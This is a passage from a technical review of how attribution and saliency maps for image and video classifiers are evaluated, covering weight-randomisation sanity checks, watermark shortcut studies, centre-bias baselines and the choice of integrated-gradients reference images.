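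Other measures can give different results. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the cascade to a vision transformer designed to be interpretable. Randomizing the final classification layer lowered the rank correlation more than the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Once all the blocks were random, the example maps had changed a great deal.

Binder and colleagues also object to randomising the network from the top down, because the lower layers keep their trained weights while the upper ones are random. If those lower layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark before and after randomisation. They demonstrated this on VGG-16 by keeping the layers up to the twelfth and randomising the rest. Maps from layer-wise relevance propagation still marked facial features, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick,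 and still left the grass and a lake unmarked.

Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. Suppose one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another of the same size. By the paper's formula, when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total matches or exceeds it in at most about 3 per cent of random draws of the weights. A map that follows contributions will therefore keep much of its layout.

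When Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolutional layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original scores because skip connections carried much of the signal around that layer. The attribution map hardly changed, as a faithful map should when the scores stay similar.

These arguments apply to the intermediate steps of the cascade. They don't defend guided backpropagation, whose maps barely changed even when Adebayo and colleagues had randomised every layer. With every layer random, only the image lies below the random weights, so by the argument about strong activations, the map should follow bright pixels. That would explain why the map looks the same, but it would also confirm that the map contains little of what the network learned.

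As further evidence, Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with patches from a blurred copy and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did much better than the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients, although those three had done better in the weight test. This shows that the two kinds of test measure different things. But blurring barely alters a smooth patch and removes the detail from a patch full of edges, so the procedure may favour maps that follow edges. Running an edge detector through the same procedure would show how much it favours them.

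Binder and colleagues accept that changing a network's weights should change its maps. They recommend the weight-randomisation test only for checking whether the weights have any effect, not for ranking the methods that pass. The test is much easier to defend as a check than as a ranking, because the size of the change depends on noise and on whatever the randomisation left intact, as well as on sensitivity to the weights.

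### When the task makes the two maps agree

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raise the separate objection that the maps for a trained and a random network could agree even if the attribution method described both networks correctly. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so the correct map for a trained network marks the digit. A random network may also respond to the digit, because random filters are reasonable feature extractors. Adebayo and colleagues themselves mention earlier work that used untrained networks to remove noise from a single image and to fill in its missing parts. ImageNet photographs have a similar problem, since many show one centred object. Padding also biases both networks towards the centre, which would make their maps still more alike.

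Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to attend to something that a random network has no reason to prefer:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whether an image was complete. Its guided backpropagation maps for complete digits differed clearly from those of a random network.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99 per cent accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the gradient map each marked the object that the network needed.
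- They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and gave the pair the label of whichever belonged to a chosen group of five classes. A fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached about 77 per cent accuracy. In the examples shown, its maps marked only the espresso, while maps from a random network and from the same network before fine-tuning marked both.

Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on the weights. Whether it does also depends on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the randomisation tests to networks that locate objects and reports that the maps for one of them, EfficientDet-D0, passed.

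However, this doesn't make guided backpropagation useful on ordinary photographs. If a trained and a random network produce the same outline of a junco, the user can't tell from the outline which network made it, even if it is correct for both. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that the weight test is too weak to choose between methods, because both methods they tested passed it on the new tasks. Their evidence is mainly example maps, so it shows that the dependence on weights exists but not how often a user could rely on it.

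### Weights that differ by accident

A map can also depend heavily on the weights without showing much of what the network learned from the data. Training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order, so two networks with the same design, data and accuracy end up with different weights. Woerl measured how much their maps differ. For the main experiment, Woerl trained 30 ResNet-18 networks on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, to between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent accuracy. For each image, the signal was the size of the average map over the 30 networks, and the noise was the size of the pixel-by-pixel standard deviation.

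The gradient map had a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.59, so the part that varied between networks was about 70 per cent larger than the part they shared. The ratio was 0.70 for integrated gradients and 0.39 for SHAP, which estimates each feature's average contribution over many combinations of features. Grad-CAM was the only kind of map with a ratio above 1, reaching 2.36 on the top layer. In some of Woerl's examples, gradient maps from two networks marked almost entirely different parts of the same golf ball.

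In a separate comparison, giving every network the same initial weights raised the ratio for gradients from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random order of training also contributed to the noise. In smaller networks, extra depth and ReLUs lowered the ratio, while extra filters in each layer raised it. Averaging the maps of 30 networks should increase the ratio by a factor of about 5.5, because independent noise shrinks with the square root of the number of networks.

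The maps may vary because the networks rely on different parts of the golf ball, in which case a faithful method would also give different maps. The average map is useful to someone studying golf balls or tumours, but it may not describe any of the 30 networks correctly. Woerl's result also changes how to read the weight test, because if two equally well-trained networks give very different gradient maps, a large difference between a trained and a random network is unsurprising. A better comparison would check whether the trained network's map is closer to a second trained network's map than to a random network's.

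### Changing the class instead of the weights

Changing the class that a map explains tests the attribution method without randomising any of the network. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, used attribution methods to explain a classifier's first and second choices for the same image. They took the highest-scoring 5 per cent of pixels in each map and calculated the share that appeared in both sets. A method passed if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below 50 per cent. They sampled 1,000 images from each of two collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, kept those that the classifier got right, and tested four convolutional networks.

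Grad-CAM often failed, as did Ablation-CAM, which weights feature maps by the effect of removing them. Score-CAM, which weights them by the class score they produce when used as masks, passed on most networks but failed on VGG-19. Grad-CAM did separate the two animals in the picture of a cat and a dog, but there the evidence for the two classes was in different places. A classifier's top two classes are often similar breeds or objects, and the evidence for both may be in the same place, such as one animal's head, so two faithful maps could overlap completely.

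On a coarse 7 by 7 map, the 5 per cent cut-off covers only about two and a half cells, so the result can also depend on whether one or two cells have the highest values for both classes. A failure in this test is therefore a reason to examine the method on images with two separate objects before concluding that it ignores the class.

Williamson and colleagues also propose a new method, CASE. It starts from the gradient that Grad-CAM uses and removes the part that points in the same direction as the average gradient for classes the network often confuses with the target. CASE passed the test on every network, as expected from a method designed to remove what the classes share.

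Gupta and Arora had earlier proposed making classes compete for each pixel. They compute gradient times input for every class and keep a positive score for the chosen class only if it is the highest, and a negative score only if it is the lowest. When the gradients are random and there are 1,000 classes, very few pixels keep a score. On VGG-19, the map became almost blank when they randomised any one layer, so the method passed the weight test. A trained network's map does not go blank because the chosen class scores much higher than most others and its gradient is more strongly related to the image.

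Both methods show only what favours one class over the others, which is narrower than what an ordinary attribution map shows. If the bird's beak adds 5 to the score for "junco" and 6 to the score for "goldfinch", the competition removes it from the junco map, even though the classifier would have given "junco" a lower score without it. A dark pixel may therefore still have affected the score.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

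In a well-known success for attribution maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) studied a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. They found that relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one of the classes, and concluded that the map had exposed a shortcut the classifier had learned. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a map would highlight such a watermark even if the classifier had not learned to associate it with a class.

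They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 pixels wide, and a light, translucent logo with text that covered about 12 per cent of the pixels. In the main experiment it always appeared near the top. They trained networks with three convolutional layers on three versions of the data:

- In the *confounded* version, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had the watermark.
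- In the *balanced* version, half of each class had it, so it carried no information about the class.
- In the third version, no training image had it.

The first table gives the area under the ROC curve for telling dogs from cats, multiplied by 100 (so 50 is chance) and averaged over 25 networks per version.

| Training images | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
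| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks trained on confounded images had learned the shortcut, since they lost 13 points when the watermark stopped indicating the class. The networks trained on balanced images did about equally well on all three tests.

Clark and colleagues then compared maps of the same test images with and without the watermark. They used five methods: integrated gradients; deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation; gradient SHAP, which averages gradients between the image and a reference image; and two versions of relevance propagation, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. LRP-ε adds a small stabilising constant to the basic rule, and LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately. They also used an edge-detecting Laplace filter and the raw pixel values as controls that involved no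 network.

Each map's score is the average absolute attribution in the watermark area divided by the average over the whole image. A score of 2 means that watermark pixels received, on average, twice as much attribution as pixels in the image overall. The second table gives mean scores for watermarked cat images, then the percentage of the variation in scores across all test images that each factor explained.

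| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training | Variation explained by watermark in test image | Variation explained by confounded or balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 67% | 3% |
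| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 54% | 3% |
| Laplace filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 39% | 0% |
| Raw pixels | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 51% | 0% |

For the same cat images without the watermark, the five methods scored between 0.99 and 1.24. A spatial prior can't explain the high scores, because it would have favoured that area with or without the watermark. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results.

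All five methods gave the watermark more than its share of the attribution, whether or not it was related to the class. Its scores were highest in the networks trained without watermarks. Clark and colleagues conclude that conspicuous features of the test image drive attribution and what the network learned has little influence.

To separate edges from brightness, they repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures looked the same, and the retrained networks were about as accurate as before. The Laplace filter (with absolute values), deconvolution and LRP-αβ still marked the watermark. But gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark area less attribution when the watermark was present. Integrated gradients did the same for two of the three kinds of training and showed no visible shift for networks trained without watermarks.

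Multiplication by the input explains much of this reversal. These three methods scale attribution by the pixel's value or by its distance from a reference image of zeros, and a light watermark has high pixel values in the usual encoding but low ones after inversion. Inversion also makes the reference image white instead of black. If the colours are inverted and the first layer is adjusted so that the network's output for each picture stays the same, the absolute gradient map doesn't change, but gradient times input still changes at each pixel from $x_i g_i$ to $-(1-x_i)g_i$, where $g_i$ is the original gradient.

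A second experiment used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. Clark and colleagues separated each photograph into hue, lightness and saturation, and changed only the lightness. In the confounded version, they darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. Networks trained on confounded images scored 96.8 on similar images and 64.3 on balanced ones, so they had learned to rely on lightness.

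Four of the five methods nevertheless attributed more to the lightness channel in brightened images and less in darkened ones after every kind of training. The fifth, deconvolution, attributed more to lightness in both darkened and brightened images, but only in the networks that had learned the shortcut, as a map that reflected training should. The other four methods' lightness attributions also differed more between darkened and brightened images in those networks, especially for LRP-αβ, so training had some effect on their maps too.

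### Informative features and features the network uses

Clark and colleagues judge the maps mainly by whether they pick out features that are informative about the class, but a map can be faithful without doing so. For a watermark $w$ and a class $y$, being informative and being used by the network are separate conditions:

$$P(y \mid w) \neq P(y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_y(x \text{ with } w) \neq s_y(x \text{ without } w)$$

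The first is a fact about the data and the second a fact about the classifier. Neither implies the other.

A feature without class information can be essential to a good classifier. Suppose one patch of an image shows fur with a brightness of 1 for cats and 2 for dogs, and a watermark, when present, adds 3 to both that patch and a patch of black background. The background patch has a brightness of 0 or 3 for either animal, so it can't distinguish cats from dogs on its own. But subtracting it from the fur patch removes the watermark and leaves 1 for a cat and 2 for a dog. A faithful map of contributions therefore has to mark the background patch when the watermark is present. Clark and colleagues call such features suppressors and regard attribution to them as a problem for anyone searching for shortcuts. Their warning about what users infer from a map is fair, but it doesn't show that the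 map is wrong about the network.

The watermark affected even the networks trained without watermarks, which could not have learned to associate it with dogs. Their score fell from 89.8 on clean images to 87.1 on balanced ones and 84.7 on confounded ones. Most watermarks in the confounded set are on dogs, so a watermark that raised the "dog" score should have improved the result relative to the balanced set. The lower score suggests that the watermark pushed these networks towards "cat" on average, although the results varied considerably between networks. Some attribution to the watermark would therefore be faithful for these networks.

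The size of the attribution is harder to defend. Adding watermarks to half of the clean test images, regardless of class, lowered ROC area by 2.7 points for the networks trained without watermarks and by 0.6 points for those trained on balanced images. The maps match this order, with more attribution on the watermark for the first group. But ROC area fell by 7.3 points for the networks trained on confounded images, and their maps gave the watermark only slightly more attribution than the balanced networks' maps did. If attribution had followed the watermark's effect on the answers, the confounded networks should have stood out. The loss in ROC area is an indirect measure of that effect, because it records only changes in the ranking of cats and dogs, but the mismatch counts against these maps.

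In the table, the watermark's presence explains 45 to 67 per cent of the variation. This is weak evidence against the maps, because even a faithful map should change when something that affects the network appears in the image. Whether the network had learned the shortcut explains only 2 to 3 per cent, which is much stronger evidence against them. A user who saw a bright watermark in one of these maps could not have told whether the network had learned the shortcut. In another comparison, whether the training images were balanced or had no watermarks explained 10 to 33 per cent of the variation, so training did matter. Clark and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they call the maps largely independent of the model.

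The way they processed the maps may also have hidden some of the effect of training. In the networks that learned the shortcut, the watermark should count as evidence for "dog", while in those trained without watermarks it apparently tended to count for "cat". Taking absolute values removes this difference. Adebayo and colleagues had found that the sign was the part of integrated gradients that changed with the weights, and Binder and colleagues also recommend testing signed scores. Dividing by the average attribution over the image also removes information about the size of the effect, because a watermark that changes the score by 0.1 and one that changes it by 10 can receive the same share.

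The study tested five methods with default settings on small convolutional networks. It did not test Grad-CAM, the plain gradient, methods that mask the image, or any transformers. Clark and colleagues defend the default settings by arguing that tuning a method requires knowing the right answer in advance, which users rarely do. An experiment could distinguish an unfaithful map from a faithful map of an uninformative feature by keeping the signs of the attributions and recording how much the watermark changes each network's class score on each image. Across the three kinds of training, the values in a faithful map of contributions should rise and fall with that change.

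## Choosing baselines: control maps and reference images

Researchers who score attribution maps have to choose a control map and, for some methods, a reference image. A weak control map makes an attribution method look better than it is, and changing the reference image changes the attribution map.

### A central control map with measured proportions

Gaze researchers needed good control maps early because models that ignore the image, such as Tatler and Vincent's, could predict gaze better than saliency maps. A common choice is a Gaussian centered on the image, but its width and shape affect how hard it is to outperform. Clarke and Tatler (2014), in *Deriving an appropriate baseline for describing fixation behaviour*, compared several versions on ten eye-tracking datasets covering free viewing, memory tasks, search, and naming or describing what a picture showed.

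They recommend a blob that is wider than it is tall:

$$q(x,y)\propto\exp\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x^2}{\sigma^2}+\frac{y^2}{\nu\sigma^2}\right)\right],\qquad \sigma^2=0.22,\quad \nu=0.45$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are distances from the centre in units of half the picture's width. The paper gives $\sigma^2$ as 0.22 in its results and 0.23 in its final recommendation. With 0.22, the standard deviation on a picture of 800 by 600 pixels is about 188 pixels horizontally and 126 vertically. The picture's shape accounts for only part of this difference, because most of the pictures had a height-to-width ratio of 0.75, while the ratio of vertical to horizontal variance was 0.45.

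Clarke and Tatler measured how well each blob separated real fixations from points spread evenly over the picture. Averaged over the ten collections, the ROC area was about 0.70 for a round blob, 0.71 for one that followed the picture's shape, and 0.72 for the recommended one. Fitting the blob to each experiment or each viewer barely improved the result. With fewer than about 15 trials per viewer, individual fits did worse than the fixed blob.

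A difference of 0.01 matters when the models under test barely beat the control. Clarke and Tatler cite an evaluation by Judd, Durand and Torralba in which only two saliency models outperformed a central blob that followed the picture's shape. Their margins were 0.018 and 0.028. If the recommended blob improved on that one by 0.01 there too, the margins would shrink to 0.008 and 0.018.

The recommended fixed blob fitted one collection poorly. In that collection, people searched street scenes for pedestrians, and their fixations formed a horizontal band. The blob reached 0.703, compared with 0.729 for one fitted to the experiment. It is also too wide for brief presentations, because early fixations are more central than later ones. For trials with fewer than ten fixations, Clarke and Tatler suggest $\sigma^2=0.23-0.29/n$, where $n$ is the number of fixations per trial. The formula gives a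 negative variance when $n=1$, so it only works for two or more fixations.

### Shuffled scores and information gain

Another way to handle central bias is to change the control locations. The ordinary ROC area compares fixated points with points spread evenly over the picture, so any map that favors the center scores above 0.5. The shuffled ROC area takes its control points from fixations on other pictures. These fixations have the same central bias, so a map that is the same for every picture has the same distribution of values at fixated and control points and scores about 0.5 over the whole collection.

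Shuffling also changes which map is best. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2018), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, treat the ROC area as a choice between two points, one fixated and one not. If $p(x,y\mid I)$ is the probability of a fixation on picture $I$ and $p_c(x,y)$ is the central bias, the best map for the shuffled score is

$$S(x,y)=\frac{p(x,y\mid I)}{p_c(x,y)}$$

Suppose a point in the middle has a fixation probability of 0.020 on this picture and also 0.020 on average, while a point in the corner has 0.006 on this picture and 0.001 on average. A map does better on the ordinary score if it ranks the middle first, but better on the shuffled score if it ranks the corner first, because the corner gets six times its usual share of fixations and the middle only its usual share. A model that correctly predicts gaze, including the central bias, can therefore do worse on the shuffled score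 unless the bias is divided out first. In a simulation with a known fixation distribution, Kümmerer and colleagues confirmed that no single map performed best on all seven scores they tested.

Information gain measures, in bits, how much a model improves on a control map. It avoids this conflict because the predicted probabilities themselves are the map that scores best on it. If the model gives a fixated cell a probability of 0.02 and the central control gives it 0.005, the gain is log₂(0.02/0.005) = 2 bits. With a uniform control over 400 cells, each cell has a probability of 0.0025, so the gain is 3 bits, and the extra bit comes from position alone.

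When the control matches the average distribution of fixations, no map that ignores the picture can gain anything on average. For a fixed map $q$, the average gain over the collection is

$$\sum_{x,y}p_c(x,y)\log_2\frac{q(x,y)}{p_c(x,y)}\le 0$$

with equality only when $q$ equals $p_c$. If the control is a poor fit, however, a better-fitting blob can gain bits without any information about the picture.

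Jia and Bruce (2020), in *Revisiting Saliency Metrics*, argue that scores comparing a saliency map with a blurred record of fixations can't measure performance across datasets, because the width of the blur is ambiguous. They propose a new score based on the area under the ROC curve to deal with centre bias.

The principle behind information gain applies to attribution maps, although the measure itself doesn't transfer directly because these maps are not probability distributions and often contain negative values. Anyone who scores an attribution map can use the same metric to score a map that depends only on position, then report the difference.

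### An empty border can raise the score

A saliency map may also benefit from central bias without having a bright centre. Filters produce unreliable values where they extend past the edge of the image, so some programs set the border of the map to zero. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2008), whose *SUN* model gives high scores to statistically improbable features, pointed out that the zeroed border alone raises the ROC area.

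The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Take a map that is 1 everywhere except for a border of zeros. Let $a$ be the share of fixations inside the border and $b$ the share of control points inside it. If ties count as half, the ROC area is

$$A=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{a-b}{2}$$

On an 800-by-600-pixel picture, a 60-pixel border leaves 68 per cent of the picture inside. If fixations follow Clarke and Tatler's blob, 92 per cent of them fall inside, so the ROC area is 0.62. A 30-pixel border gives an ROC area of 0.57. A blank rectangle can therefore score clearly above chance with no information about the picture. With shuffled control points, the shares of fixations and control points inside the border are nearly equal, so the advantage disappears.

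The same formula applies to attribution maps if $a$ is the share of object pixels inside the border and $b$ is the share of background pixels inside it. The remedy proposed for RectGrad's bright borders is to set gradients near the edge to zero. Where objects are mostly central, this can therefore improve a localisation score even if it removes correct attributions.

### Centre maps as competitors for attribution methods

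In the early pointing-game results, always choosing the centre of the image did far better on PASCAL VOC than on COCO. A recent study of video classifiers includes centre and random maps alongside its attribution methods and shows a similar dependence on the dataset.

In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) tested maps for VideoMamba, a network that cuts video frames into patches and processes the patches one after another while updating a fixed-size internal state. Their method, also called READ, splits the final state into each patch's contribution. They compared it with integrated gradients, Layer-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM) and MambaLRP, a version of relevance propagation for this kind of network.

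The table's first three columns give the insertion score minus the deletion score when the map ranks patches within each frame. They cover Something-Something v2 (people handling objects), Kinetics-400 (human actions) and COIN (step-by-step tasks). The last two columns, pointing and overlap, use annotated boxes around hands and objects in 300 Something-Something clips. Pointing is the share of frames in which the map's highest point lies in a box, and overlap compares the top quarter of the map with the boxes.

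| Map | Something-Something | Kinetics | COIN | Pointing | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 | −0.029 | −0.032 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Centre | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.009 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.205 | 0.236 | 0.250 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.281 | 0.241 | 0.209 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| READ | 0.364 | 0.433 | 0.467 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| MambaLRP | 0.451 | 0.536 | 0.564 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

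On Something-Something, the centre map beats the random map by 0.132, which is 56 per cent of the margin by which integrated gradients beats the random map. On COIN, the corresponding figure is 15 per cent. A reader who saw only a random control would therefore overestimate how much of the result requires knowledge of the video, and the error would be much larger on Something-Something than on COIN.

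The localisation scores are more sensitive to position. The centre map scores the same as integrated gradients on pointing, and beats both integrated gradients and Layer-CAM on overlap. READ scores 0.01 higher than the centre map on overlap. Even the random map points inside a box in 44 per cent of frames, because the boxes around hands and objects fill so much of the picture.

But maps with equal scores can still differ. When Trędowicz and colleagues replaced all the network's weights with random ones, the new integrated gradients maps had an absolute correlation of only 0.01 with the old ones. The method's maps for the network's first and second choices had a correlation of 0.32, the lowest of the four methods. The centre map cannot change in either test. Integrated gradients therefore depends strongly on the network and the class, which its pointing score can't show. Scoring only the 30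 per cent of frames in which the centre lies outside every box would make the comparison more informative.

### A preference for the first frame

Position in time can also bias a map. VideoMamba processes the patches in both directions, and the classifier uses the state at the end of the backward pass. The first frame enters that pass last, so its influence has the least time to decay. A method that sums the magnitudes of contributions will therefore tend to give the first frame higher scores, regardless of its content.

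Each Kinetics clip has 16 frames, so the first frame would have the highest score in about 6 per cent of clips by chance. For the middle-sized network on Kinetics, it had the highest score in 86.7 per cent of clips with Layer-CAM, 67.0 per cent with MambaLRP, 28.0 per cent with READ and 14.7 per cent with integrated gradients. The three existing methods exceeded chance in all nine combinations of dataset and network size. READ was indistinguishable from chance in all but the three Kinetics combinations.

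Trędowicz and colleagues also ran the methods on 40 clips of pure noise, which contain no event that could justify scoring one frame above another. With the network for Something-Something, the correlation between a frame's score and its position in the clip was −0.72 for MambaLRP, 0.07 for READ and 0.04 for a random map.

They treat the preference as a bias in the methods, but some of it may be correct, because the classifier may depend more on early frames if they have more influence on the final state. On Something-Something, MambaLRP ranked whole frames better than READ by the insertion and deletion scores (0.184 compared with 0.154), despite its much stronger preference for the first frame. READ did better on COIN and, by only 0.005, on Kinetics.

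The centre map can't settle this question because it is the same in every frame. A better control would rank the frames from first to last, regardless of content. If that ranking scored nearly as well as MambaLRP's, frame order would account for most of MambaLRP's frame-ranking score.

### How integrated gradients uses its reference image

Integrated gradients gives pixel $i$ the attribution

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

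where $f$ is the class score, $x$ the image and $x'$ the reference image. As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the input changes steadily from the reference to the image. The integral averages the pixel's gradient along the way, and the factor in front multiplies that average by how far the pixel has moved.

A program approximates the integral by averaging over a finite number of steps. Sturmfels and colleagues (2020) used 500 steps in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. The attributions should add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, so if their sum is far from that value, the program needs more steps. This check works for every reference image, so it can't show which one to choose.

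If a pixel has the same value in the image and the reference, the factor in front is zero and the pixel gets no credit. With a black reference, this happens to every black pixel, however much the classifier depends on it. Sturmfels and colleagues show a killer whale whose black parts stay dark in the map for "killer whale". A reference of any other single colour, such as white, would hide the parts that match it.

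In another example, they altered a collection of handwritten digit images so that the brightness of a patch in the top left corner indicated the digit, from 0 for the digit 0 up to 255 for the digit 9. The network learned to rely on the patch. With a black reference, the patch would get no credit in any image of a 0 because it is black there, even though its blackness identifies the digit.

Zero credit is still correct as a measure of how the score changes between the reference and the image. Sundararajan and colleagues meant the reference to stand for missing features, which should get no credit. But real objects can be black, and a black reference gives their black pixels no credit even though they are not missing. The same problem arises in medicine. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a patient with a blood sugar level of zero, a fatal reading that would get no importance if the reference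 were also zero.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the zero reference "often pathological" and also objects that the path from black starts with very dark pictures unlike any in the training data, so training has done little to constrain the gradients there. A reference closer to real photographs could avoid this, but only if the blends along the path are also realistic, and Sturmfels and colleagues point out that they generally aren't.

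Black remains a common choice despite these objections. For example, *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which explains vision networks through the concepts they respond to, uses a uniformly black image. The choice can also be hard to identify from code. If a program subtracts the average colour before passing an image to the network, an input of zeros represents that average colour, not black.

### How the reference image creates a spatial prior

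For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere along the path, so integrated gradients reduces to $w_i(x_i-x'_i)$. With a black reference, the average map over many images is $w_i\mu_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the average brightness at position $i$. The spatial prior is therefore the product of the classifier's learned weights and the average image.

Suppose a classifier gives every pixel a weight of 1, and the photographs have an average brightness of 0.8 in the sky and 0.4 on the ground. With a black reference, the average attribution map is twice as bright at the top as at the bottom, although the classifier treats all positions alike. The map correctly shows how much each area adds to the score relative to black, but the difference is not evidence that the classifier favors the top.

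If the reference is the mean image, with $x'_i=\mu_i$ at each position, the average map is $w_i(\mu_i-\mu_i)=0$ everywhere. This isn't true of a uniform grey reference. With a grey of 0.6, the sky in the example averages 0.2 and the ground −0.2. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the mean for ImageNet is a uniform grey image, so "mean reference" often means a single colour.

With the true mean image as the baseline, the signed attributions at each position average to zero, but their average magnitude is still $|w_i|$ times the pixel's average distance from its mean. The next table shows both averages for the linear classifier with weights 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, when every pixel has the value 0.3 in half of the images and 0.7 in the other half.

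| Reference | Average signed map | Average magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1, 0.5 |
| White (1) | −0.5, −1, −1.5, −1, −0.5 | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1, 0.5 |
| Mean image (0.5) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 |

Every row uses the same classifier. Its real preference for the centre disappears from the signed average with the mean reference and changes sign with the white reference. The magnitudes have the same shape with all three references. Many programs display magnitudes, so their users would see a bright centre whichever reference was used.

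A similar cancellation occurs in deep networks when the references are themselves photographs. Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues that Sturmfels and colleagues describe, averages integrated gradients over many references drawn from the training data. If the image and the reference swap places, the path runs through the same pictures in the opposite direction, so the average gradient stays the same and only the factor in front changes sign:

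$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x',x)=-\,\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')$$

When the images and references come from the same collection and all the maps explain the same class, each pair is equally likely to occur in either order. The attributions from the two orders cancel, so the signed average map is zero at every position. This would happen even if the classifier used only the central pixel, so a zero average doesn't show that a classifier has no preference for the centre. A researcher using such references also needs the average magnitude of the attributions or a direct measurement of how the class score responds to changes at each position.

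### Alternatives to a black reference

Each alternative makes a different assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing.

A blurred copy of the image, used as the reference, removes detail but keeps the broad layout. In the row of pixels 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, replacing each pixel by the average of itself and its two neighbours gives 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, if the end values repeat outside the row. The difference between the image and the reference is zero except for −1 and 1 beside the step. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's attribution by this difference, so only those two pixels can receive any, whatever the network has learned. In effect, the reference makes the method an edge detector. Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge that blurring favours fine detail.

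Blurring can also create an artificial frame around every map if it treats pixels outside the image as zeros. In a uniform row of ones, the same three-pixel average gives the end pixels a blurred value of 2/3. They differ from the reference by 1/3, while all the others match it and get no attribution. Repeating the outermost pixels beyond the edge during the blur avoids this frame.

The maximum-distance reference sets each colour value to 0 or 1, whichever is further from the image's value. Every pixel is then at least 0.5 away from its reference and can receive credit. But this reference is a crude negative of the photograph, and Sturmfels and colleagues themselves object that it contains a great deal of the image information a reference is supposed to lack.

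Random noise has no such connection with the image. A single noisy reference may happen to match some pixels, which then look unimportant, so Sturmfels and colleagues average over many. Averaging doesn't always solve the problem. For a linear classifier, the average attribution over uniform noise is $w_i(x_i-0.5)$, the same as for a single mid-grey reference, so mid-grey pixels still get zero attribution. In a deep network, the gradient varies with the reference, so a mid-grey pixel's attributions need not cancel when averaged.

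Adding Gaussian noise to the photograph to make baselines is more problematic. For a linear classifier, the positive and negative differences cancel, so the average attribution is zero at every pixel except where the program clips values to the valid range. Sturmfels and colleagues show that this version of expected gradients closely resembles one form of SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of an image. But that form multiplies the gradient by the noisy image, whereas expected gradients multiplies it by the noise alone, so the SmoothGrad map doesn't cancel to zero.

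An in-filled reference keeps the rest of the photograph but replaces the object with generated background, like the backgrounds that Fatima and colleagues made after cutting out objects. Comparing the image with this reference measures what the object adds to this particular scene, which is often what the user wants to know. However, every pixel outside the filled area has the same value in both images, so all the attribution must fall inside that area. A good localisation score is therefore not evidence about the classifier or the method.

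References drawn from real images avoid unnatural colours, but the choice of images matters. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains classifiers of tissue slides whose input is a set of numerical descriptions of patches. It reports that a reference of zeros may have an unintended meaning in that representation, that the dataset mean often favours the more common class, and that random patches discriminate poorly when they belong to the same class as the input. For a slide with a tumour, it therefore samples reference patches from slides without one. The map is then limited to showing what separates this slide from healthy tissue.

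*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages over references taken from the path between an initial reference and the image. This may reduce noise, but it still gives no attribution to pixels that match the initial reference. If that reference is black, a black pixel stays black along the whole path, so it matches every sampled reference and gets zero attribution.

*FRInGe* (2026) defines the reference by the network's predictions instead of by pixel values. This removes the need to choose a colour by hand, but it requires an assumption about which prediction represents missing information.

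### Tests that favour one reference over another

Sturmfels and colleagues tried to rank the references using Inception V4, a convolutional network. They removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and recorded how far the class score fell. References drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did better than most. The blurred reference did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a reference can score well because it represents missing pixels the same way the test does.

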